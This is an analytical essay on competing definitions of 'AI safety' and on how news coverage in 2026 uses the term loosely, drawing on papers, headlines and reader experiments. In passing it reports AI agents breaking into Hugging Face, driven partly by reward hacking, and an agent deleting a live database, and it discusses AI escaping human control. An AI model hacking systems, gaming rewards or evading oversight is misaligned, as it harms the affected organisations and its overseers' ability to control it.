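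Unlike noise, an attacker studies the defences and looks for a way round them. Developers can therefore learn something useful about accidents from a test on 10,000 typical questions, but very little about attacks, because an attacker will look for the one question that typical customers never ask. Lin and colleagues note that a self-driving car can drive well and still be easy to hack, while a medical system can guard its records perfectly and still give worse advice to some groups of patients. One kind of failure can also lead to another, as when a hacker takes over a car and crashes it.

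Misuse doesn't fit the distinction well. Lin and colleagues define security as resilience against attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. A fraudster who gets a chatbot to write a phishing email attacks none of these, and the victim is the person who receives the email, so the case falls outside their formal definition. Lin and colleagues still count deliberate misuse as a security threat because a person intends the harm.

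Agents are harder still to classify. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff had to deal with stolen access and an intruder, which is ordinarily a security problem. But no person had intended the attack, so for OpenAI it was an accident as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses the term. A main cause was reward hacking, one of the paper's five problems. This overlap between security and accidents helps explain how the AI Security Institute can study whether people will be able to oversee AI systems, a subject the early writers on superintelligence would have recognised as their own.

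### Should the definition be broad or narrow?

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a broad definition, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. They reject a definition limited to future catastrophes. They also reject one limited to the methods of safety engineering, which would exclude philosophical work on why a machine might seek power.

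Their best argument for a broad definition is that small harms and large ones often have the same cause. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb instructions because its training text contained both. A field that covered only bomb instructions would separate researchers studying the same flaw. The definition still excludes work that aims only to make AI more useful. Preventing the pharmacy assistant from giving wrong doses would be safety research, while correcting the closing times it gives mostly would not, although both would make it more accurate.

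Some of the support for this view is weaker than it looks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite Amodei and colleagues as an example of a definition similar to theirs, but those researchers explicitly set privacy and fairness apart. Some people also fear that a broad field would neglect catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophe will still come first if it does the most to reduce harm. That is true in the field they imagine, where people choose projects purely on merit, but real funders also respond to headlines and elections, however the field is defined.

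Yudkowsky argues for a narrow term. He told Albergotti that he wants different names for "having AIs not kill everyone" and for making sure that banks' AI systems give fair loans, because they are different problems. Suppose a government announces £10 million for AI safety and spends £9.5 million on fair lending and content filters. Ministers can truthfully say they fund AI safety, though only £500,000 goes towards preventing extinction.

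Yudkowsky also said that most people who work on AI bias have been scornful of extinction risk, and he guessed that they were broadening the term "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts". The article contains no evidence for this guess. Nelson replied that work on safe algorithms had always covered a broad range of harms, and that other people were trying to narrow it.

Both histories can be right, because Yudkowsky is talking about the phrase "AI safety", which his circle used when few others did, while Nelson is talking about research on harmful algorithms, which existed for years under other names. Neither history shows which usage would be better now. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risk, suggested to Albergotti that people worried about deepfakes should say "deepfakes", which avoids the argument. This works well in conversation,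 but an institute or conference that deals with several dangers still needs a name that covers them all.

Other people mainly want to separate the prevention of disasters from decisions about what AI may say, because voters disagree bitterly about content rules while hardly anybody favours biological weapons. When a White House advisory committee discussed the term in 2024, one attendee worried that conservatives would come to equate AI safety with "woke AI". Fifteen months later, Lutnick removed "safety" from the American institute's name while complaining about censorship, which is roughly what the attendee had feared. The administration also disliked regulation generally, so the institute might have been renamed anyway.

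Albergotti also argues on practical grounds that America's workplace safety agency protects people from physical injury, and nobody expects it to prevent discrimination, retrain workers and cut carbon emissions as well. But a field can be broader than any one agency, as medicine is. Restricting what AI may say also overlaps with preventing disasters, since a filter that blocks instructions for making a nerve agent does both. It would be easier to separate harms by severity than by whether they involve words.

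"Responsible AI" is a popular alternative among companies. The argument for the term is that it places the duty on people, since a model can't be responsible for anything. It also covers values other than preventing harm. If a computer rejects someone's loan application, that person may deserve an explanation even if the explanation protects nobody, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini agree that such concerns can fall outside safety. But "responsible" is even vaguer than "safe". A company can claim to be responsible because it has a committee and a list of principles, whereas a claim to be safe at least prompts people to ask who might get hurt. The label also doesn't protect the people who work under it. Albergotti reports that Google moved 90 percent of an ethics group called the Responsible Innovation Team into Trust and Safety.

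Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) approached the dispute in *AI Safety for Everyone* by counting what researchers publish. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work in November 2023, added papers connected to 11 influential ones, and cut 2,783 candidates to 383. They sorted these into eight types of risk. The largest type was "noise and outliers", which covers systems that do badly when data is mislabelled, unusual or corrupted. Engineers would call most of this reliability. The smallest was "undesirable behavior", which included agents that resist correction and the few papers directly about extinction.

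They conclude that the field should accept many conceptions of safety. They argue that treating extinction as the field's defining concern could drive away researchers, mislead the public and turn people who doubt predictions of extinction against safety measures in general. They also say that the risk of extinction deserves continued study.

The count partly reflects how the search was done. One of the three main search terms was "robust", which is bound to find papers about noisy data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the search also left out online forums such as LessWrong, where people worried about extinction publish much of their work. And the number of papers on a danger is weak evidence of how serious it is. Still, the review shows that a great deal of research labeled "safety" has nothing to do with superintelligence.

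Fearnley and Habli decline to pick a definition of AI safety, although Habli had proposed one in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*. They describe the broadening of "safety" as "concept creep", the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for how ideas about harm expand. In the 1970s, researchers used "bullying" for repeated, deliberate aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. The term now also covers adults at work and messages online, which Haslam calls horizontal creep, and single or unintended acts, which he calls vertical creep. Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" has spread horizontally to injustice and human extinction, and vertically to milder harms such as low mood after too much time with a chatbot.

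Extinction is a late addition if the history starts where Fearnley and Habli start it, with traditional safety engineering, which dealt with injury and damage to property and the environment. But for the people who first used the phrase "AI safety", extinction was the central concern, and faulty products came later.

Fearnley and Habli think the expansion has drawn attention to harms that engineers used to overlook, but has also caused quarrels within the field and made it easier for companies to present any improvement as progress on safety. They ask researchers and officials to state which conception they are using, and think a good place to do this is the safety case, a structured argument that outsiders can examine. A pharmacy chain might say in its safety case that it had tested its assistant for wrong doses and leaked records, but not for answers that frighten anxious customers. A doctor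 who thought the omission mattered could then object.

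## Why news coverage uses the term loosely

Reporters have less space to define "AI safety" than researchers or officials writing long documents, so readers often have to work out from the rest of a story whether "safety" means right answers, secure software or the survival of humanity. Five causes seem likely. No study appears to have counted how often news stories leave the meaning open, so the evidence for each cause is either related research or an inference from individual articles.

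### Short headlines and borrowed words

A headline has room for perhaps ten words, so a qualifier is easy to cut. On 25 September 2026, the technology publisher O'Reilly Media titled its weekly digest "AI's Safety Problem". Smith (2026), in *This Week in AI*, listed the contents as "Safety failures, sponsored agents", and efforts to spread AI's benefits. A reader can't tell from the headline and summary whether a chatbot gave bad medical advice or an agent broke into somebody's computer.

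The idea that headlines are vague because they have to be short is an inference, and lack of space can't be the whole explanation. A more specific term can take almost no extra space. "AI's Control Problem" is one character longer than "AI's Safety Problem". In the summary line of *Anthropic files for IPO, touting AI's ability to "improve how humans live"*, CBS News mentions mounting "concerns about AI going rogue", which is one word longer than "concerns about AI safety" and much more specific. A digest of several stories may need a broad word, but a report of one event usually doesn't.

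Reporters also repeat the word "safety" as a company, campaigner or official used it. On 28 November 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported a speech in which Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, stressed the company's "safety-first" culture on the day of its initial public offering. A few paragraphs later, Nolan uses the phrase without quotation marks, so it reads more like a description than Anthropic's claim about itself.

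Repeating a source's word does little harm if the story explains it. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, Fortune (2026) reported Coxon's complaint that AI companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. The article had already mentioned AI's "potential to elude human control", so readers could tell which danger Coxon meant.

TechTarget's *The AI market does not understand AI safety* warns businesses against confusing "responsible AI" with safe AI, and explains that AI safety examines whether a system produces harmful content. TechTarget, a trade publication, took that definition from Chatterbox Labs, a company that sells AI safety products and whose technology chief had been a guest on TechTarget's podcast. The definition leaves out harmful actions that involve no harmful content, such as an agent wiping a database.

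*Disappointment or hype?*, an analysis of three prominent American daily newspapers, found that coverage was more positive in tone when only developers or vendors discussed their own AI tools. Overall, the newspapers were cautious and wrote more about everyday uses than about speculative futures. The study supports the general idea that sources influence reporters, but it measured tone, so it doesn't show that reporters adopt a source's meaning of "safety".

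### One label for many dangers

A third cause is the range of dangers that reporters have to cover. On 23 September 2026 the Straits Times, a Singapore newspaper, published *A normie’s guide to understanding the global AI safety debate* for ordinary people outside the AI world. In it, Jaipragas (2026) complains that jargon such as "recursive self-improvement" and "p(doom)" makes the debate harder to follow by the day. The guide then lists the feared outcomes, which range from mass unemployment to human extinction and include home-made cyberattacks and biological weapons.

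Jaipragas is right that the jargon shuts people out, but a reader who doesn't know "p(doom)" at least knows to look it up. Both words in "AI safety" are familiar, so a reader who takes it to mean accurate answers may finish an article without discovering the mistake. The guide's opening list also includes only large-scale harms, not individual harms such as a wrong dose or a leaked medical record.

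The same company can therefore face opposite complaints about its safety. An article on the AI Now Institute's website quotes the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, who says Anthropic has focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Many of Anthropic's other critics think it takes the possibility of catastrophe too lightly. The headline "Critics question Anthropic's safety record" would be accurate for either complaint.

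Two content analyses from 2025 measured which AI risks the news covers. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) studied English-language news sites in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It searched a public news database for 40 keywords and found 921,057 links from January 2022 to October 2024. Removing press-release sites and other sources that weren't on a list of news outlets left 178,172 links. Many of those pages were missing or behind paywalls, so the final sample was 31,252 articles from 115 sites.

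The language model GPT-4o did most of the coding. It first decided whether each article described an effect of AI on people, organisations or society. To check it, the researchers labelled 300 articles themselves and calculated an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged articles that belonged in the category) with recall (the share of articles in the category that the model flagged):

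F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

GPT-4o's score, averaged over articles with and without effects, was 0.82, about what a model with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.75 would score. It found effects in 20,935 articles in the full sample, or 67 percent, while the researchers had found them in 77 percent of their 300 articles. Chance could explain a gap of about 5 points with a sample of 300, so GPT-4o probably missed some effects.

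GPT-4o then identified the negative effects and sorted them using a list of risks from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which merges 56 earlier lists. Socioeconomic and environmental harms were the most common type overall, though much less so in Indian and Israeli outlets than in those of the other four countries. Problems in how people interact with AI got less attention. Right-leaning American outlets gave the most prominence to malicious use, while left-leaning ones gave the most to socioeconomic and environmental harms. Americans who read different outlets could therefore form different ideas of what a safe system would prevent.

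The MIT list is similarly ambiguous because one of its seven domains, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", includes both systems that pursue goals in conflict with people's and systems that lack ability or robustness. Totals for that domain can't show whether newspapers were writing about wrong goals or ordinary errors.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) covers 27 countries and sorts risks differently. Societal risks ranked first, followed by legal and rights-related, cognitive, content safety, existential and environmental risks. Existential risks ranked fourth in Europe and fifth elsewhere. "Content safety" here means problems such as hate speech and pornographic deepfakes, while extinction falls in a separate category. Many headlines in autumn 2026 instead used "safety" for the danger that people might lose control of AI.

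These analyses show that the news covers a wide range of AI dangers. They didn't record how often reporters called those dangers "safety", so the claim that this range makes the word vague is an inference. Allaham and colleagues' sample also ends almost two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which may have changed the balance of coverage. *Perceptions of AI* (2026), by the media-measurement firm CARMA, uses 6,006 newer articles from 45 markets, published between January and June 2026. But it was designed to study sentiment, trust and the framing of AI, and its stated aims don't include separating the meanings of "safety".

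### Stories about rival camps

Reporters often present a complicated subject as a contest between groups, and "AI safety" then becomes the name of one side. Nolan's article of 28 November describes Anthropic's "acrimonious breakup with the AI safety movement", and quotes a former OpenAI safety researcher, Steven Adler, who says the company is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". In both phrases, the term identifies a group of people. Readers can learn who has fallen out with whom without learning what either group wants to prevent, although Nolan does explain it.

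Once "AI safety" names a side, it can also stand for a political position. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 26 October that Anthropic had told investors its stance on AI safety might attract political hostility or unfair regulation. The risk was to the company's business, and no system had failed.

Research supports this cause better than the others. *Less hype, more drama*, from the University of Manchester, describes a study that found continuing power struggles among governments, companies, experts and citizens in three newspapers' AI coverage. All three commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. The researchers call the pattern a "mediated technological drama", in which journalists take part in the story as well as report it. They also warn against dismissing such coverage as hype, because AI is a political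 subject. The study supports the idea that news stories are built around conflict, but not the claim that conflict blurs the meaning of "safety".

Guides to the debate also divide people into camps. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) contrasts people worried about far-future risks with people alarmed by what chatbots and deepfakes are already doing. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, which describes the ideological camps, began as a talk for incoming AI journalists, so some reporters learn about the subject this way before they write about it. Justen discloses that his employer, a centre for AI journalism, gets money from a major participant in the debate.

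Such guides help readers understand people's motives and who funds them, but they can mislead readers about what terms mean. ITPro Today's 2023 guide, *Doomsday to Utopia*, says "AI safety" used to mean practical problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Albergotti's account is nearly the reverse, in which a small group worried about superintelligence used the term first. Neither is wholly wrong, because researchers did study accidents under that name from 2016, but the two accounts give readers different original meanings.

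News stories that sort people into camps also leave out people whose concerns no movement represents. One example is a pharmacist who has seen a chatbot give a wrong dose but has no opinion about superintelligence or the politics of deepfakes. These stories omit that concern even though many readers would think of it first.

### A word that changes meaning within an argument

Writers sometimes start with one meaning of a word and finish with another. Masley (2026) describes this happening with the word "scientific" in *AI safety “isn’t scientific” but that doesn’t matter much* (28 November 2026). When critics call AI safety unscientific, they may mean that researchers can't yet test predictions of an AI catastrophe by experiment, or that the predictions break the laws of science, as a perpetual motion machine would. Masley accepts the first criticism and says it applies equally to economics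 and to forecasts of war. He objects when critics establish the first and then conclude that people worried about AI believe in magic, which would follow only from the second.

"Safe" allows the same mistake:

1. In tests, the assistant almost never wrote anything harmful.
2. So the assistant is safe.
3. It is fine to give a safe assistant access to the company's bank account.
4. So it is fine to give this assistant access to the company's bank account.

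"Safe" means "produces no harmful content" in the second line and "won't misuse its access" in the third, although each of the first three lines can sound reasonable. The conclusion needs evidence about how the assistant behaves with money, which the tests didn't provide.

TechTarget's article makes a milder shift, first tying safety to harmful content, then adding bias and the strength of a system's controls, and ending with the vendor's chief executive asking for systems that are "safe, secure, robust and tested". A business that began reading with a question about offensive replies would finish with a much longer list of things to check. Masley says he has seen the argument about science many times but gives no count, and nobody appears to have studied the equivalent with "safe". The claim that writers often make this shift is therefore inferred from examples.

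### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement objects that Anthropic is racing to be the first to develop recursively self-improving AI (AI systems used to build better AI systems, which then do the same), even though the company itself warns that such systems might escape human control and concentrate power. The signatories also accuse the company of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for rules that suit it, and using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff, and they conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

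In the statement, "safe" describes how a company behaves. None of its accusations concern whether the Claude models give correct answers, protect personal data or suit children, so they would all still apply if Claude never made another factual error. Someone could consistently sign the statement and use Claude because it was the most accurate chatbot available.

The statement also combines two dangers that need different remedies. One is that an AI system escapes human control and nobody can stop it. The other is that AI concentrates power in its owners, whom everybody else then has reason to fear even if the system obeys them perfectly. Better oversight by Anthropic would reduce the first danger but might increase the second, because a company gains more power from a system it can fully control.

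The first signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed alongside the founders of groups that want to pause AI development. The head of the Authors Guild also signed. By 24 November there were more than 1,000 signatories, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything".

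They may disagree about "safe" too. Nate Soares, president of MIRI, explained his reasons the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted under the username So8res (2026). He objects that leaders of AI companies admit there is a sizeable chance that superintelligent machines will destroy humanity, and excuse building them by saying they can race more safely than their competitors. He thinks anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that make companies race. A signatory who wants AI development to speed up presumably has a different complaint. The list contains names but no reasons, so it shows wide distrust of Anthropic but no shared definition of safety.

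News outlets shortened the charge in different ways. The Next Web's headline said that Nobel and Turing winners had called Anthropic "unsafe", which could easily suggest a dangerous product, but anyone who read further could tell which meaning applied. The line beneath the headline added that the company is racing to build self-improving AI. The article, Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), defined recursive self-improvement and listed the Center for AI Safety's more specific charges, including that in February Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

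The German site Dr. Web reported the statement on the day it came out. The headline of *Prominente Koalition* (Seyfferth, 2026) translates as "Prominent coalition: Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The colon attributes the claim to the coalition, but the headline uses the campaign's own wording, which is vaguer in German. *Sicher* means both "safe" and "secure", so a German reader could also suspect that hackers had broken into Anthropic's systems.

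A week later, *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (d'Ancona, 2026), in the British magazine The New World, left the word out of its headline and called the company's leaders "good guys" who could "kill us all". The wording is blunt and alarming, but it clearly refers to a threat to human life rather than to wrong answers.

The Center for AI Safety titled its 2026 press release *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, which gave reporters a ready phrase and little reason to look for a more exact one. The title uses Anthropic's reputation against it, which a more precise version, such as "Anthropic should not build self-improving AI", would not do.

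Anthropic's reply to Nolan used the same vocabulary. A spokesperson said the company had sought "a race to the top on safety", to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. Defining "safety" wouldn't settle their quarrel, because both sides are mainly talking about catastrophic risk and disagree about whether a company can make the world safer by building the technology it fears.

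### What the coverage does to readers

Researchers have tested how the content and style of AI coverage affect readers, but apparently not how a vague use of "safety" does. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou and colleagues gave Americans short packets of articles and asked for their views before and after. Two packets described language models and two described recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. In each pair, one packet used human terms, for example saying that nobody understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth packet covered catastrophic risks and major harms from AI.

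The analysis covered 815 people who passed a reading test. Hou and colleagues compared the possible explanations with a Bayes factor:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if views changed ÷ probability of the data if they didn't

A factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as probable if reading changed people's views as if it did not. Human terms made little difference. With both technologies combined, the data favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive for the other. This fits Dorsch and Deroy's finding that calling a car's AI "trustworthy" instead of "reliable" barely affected how people judged it.

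The articles about severe risks had more influence. The 97 people who read them became less positive about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000) and less confident that testing can make AI safe (Bayes factor of about 37). It was unclear whether they became more afraid of losing control of AI, which is surprising given the subject of the articles.

The result about safety testing is weaker than its Bayes factor suggests. The study compared the same readers before and after, with no comparison group, and the questions on testing differed between the two surveys. If the later questions invited more doubtful answers, confidence would appear to fall regardless of what people had read. The question about AI's effect on society doesn't seem to have had this problem, so that result is more secure. Both results come from a single session, so the study can't show how long the change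 lasted.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the common complaint that news coverage of extinction draws attention away from harms such as bias and misinformation. The three online experiments, run in 2024, involved 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants saw five headlines with opening lines about extinction, AI's present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

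Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, and people still thought AI was more capable of causing these than a catastrophe, and more likely to. There was a hint of a reduction in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The p-value after correction for multiple tests was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was slightly in the other direction and could easily have been due to chance.

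The finding is good evidence of how a handful of headlines affects readers' opinions. But readers can rate two dangers as equally serious, while a newspaper's front page and a parliament's timetable have limited room, so extinction stories could still displace other subjects there without changing anyone's ratings. Repeated exposure may also have a larger effect than a few headlines. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* cites a review of longer-term studies that found the effects of news framing lasted beyond the first exposure.

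In a simple, more direct experiment, researchers could show one group the headline "AI safety failure at pharmacy" and another "AI gives wrong doses at pharmacy", then ask both groups what they think happened and what the pharmacy should do.

### The case for a broad word

A reasonable defence of loose usage is that a broad word lets people join the debate without learning technical vocabulary. Members of the British focus groups, for example, could discuss safety checks without knowing the term "AI assurance". If newspapers wrote "misalignment" and "adversarial robustness" instead, many readers would reasonably conclude that the subject wasn't for them.

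A broad term can also be the honest choice when outsiders can't tell what went wrong, as when the Replit agent deleted a live database. "Safety incident" leaves the cause open, while "rogue AI" suggests that the system had a goal of its own. A narrow term would also be wrong for a summit or an institute that deals with many dangers.

Reporters have good reason to avoid jargon, but they can usually be specific in plain words. "Hacked", "lied", "wrong dose" and "wouldn't stop" are as easy to understand as "unsafe", and they give readers something more specific to debate. A parent who wants to know whether a homework chatbot is suitable for a ten-year-old gets little help from a story about "AI safety" that is actually about superintelligence.

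### Five headlines from autumn 2026

The table sorts five headlines by the kind of failure they concern.

| Headline | Kind of failure | Detail it needs |
|---|---|---|
| "A normie's guide to understanding the global AI safety debate" (Jaipragas, 23 September) | Several, including job losses, cyberattacks and extinction | Which dangers the guide covers |
| "AI's Safety Problem" (Smith, 25 September) | Unclear | What the systems did, and to whom |
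| "Anthropic tells IPO investors it could be targeted over its AI safety views" (Stanciuc, 26 October) | None; it concerns a company's political position | Which views, and who might object |
| "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO" (Constantin, 19 November) | Loss of control and concentration of power | That the charge is about self-improving AI |
| "Inside the cult of Anthropic: The 'good guys' who could kill us all" (d’Ancona, 25 November) | Catastrophe | How the company's work could lead to deaths |

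Three of the five are about Anthropic in the weeks around its share sale, so the five are not a fair sample of the season's news. The missing detail would often fit in a headline. "Nobel and Turing winners condemn Anthropic's race for self-improving AI" would be one word shorter than The Next Web's headline and much clearer, though it would omit the share sale. Nolan's headline about the July break-in, "OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face", identifies who acted, what they did and who was harmed in eight words, without using the word "safety".
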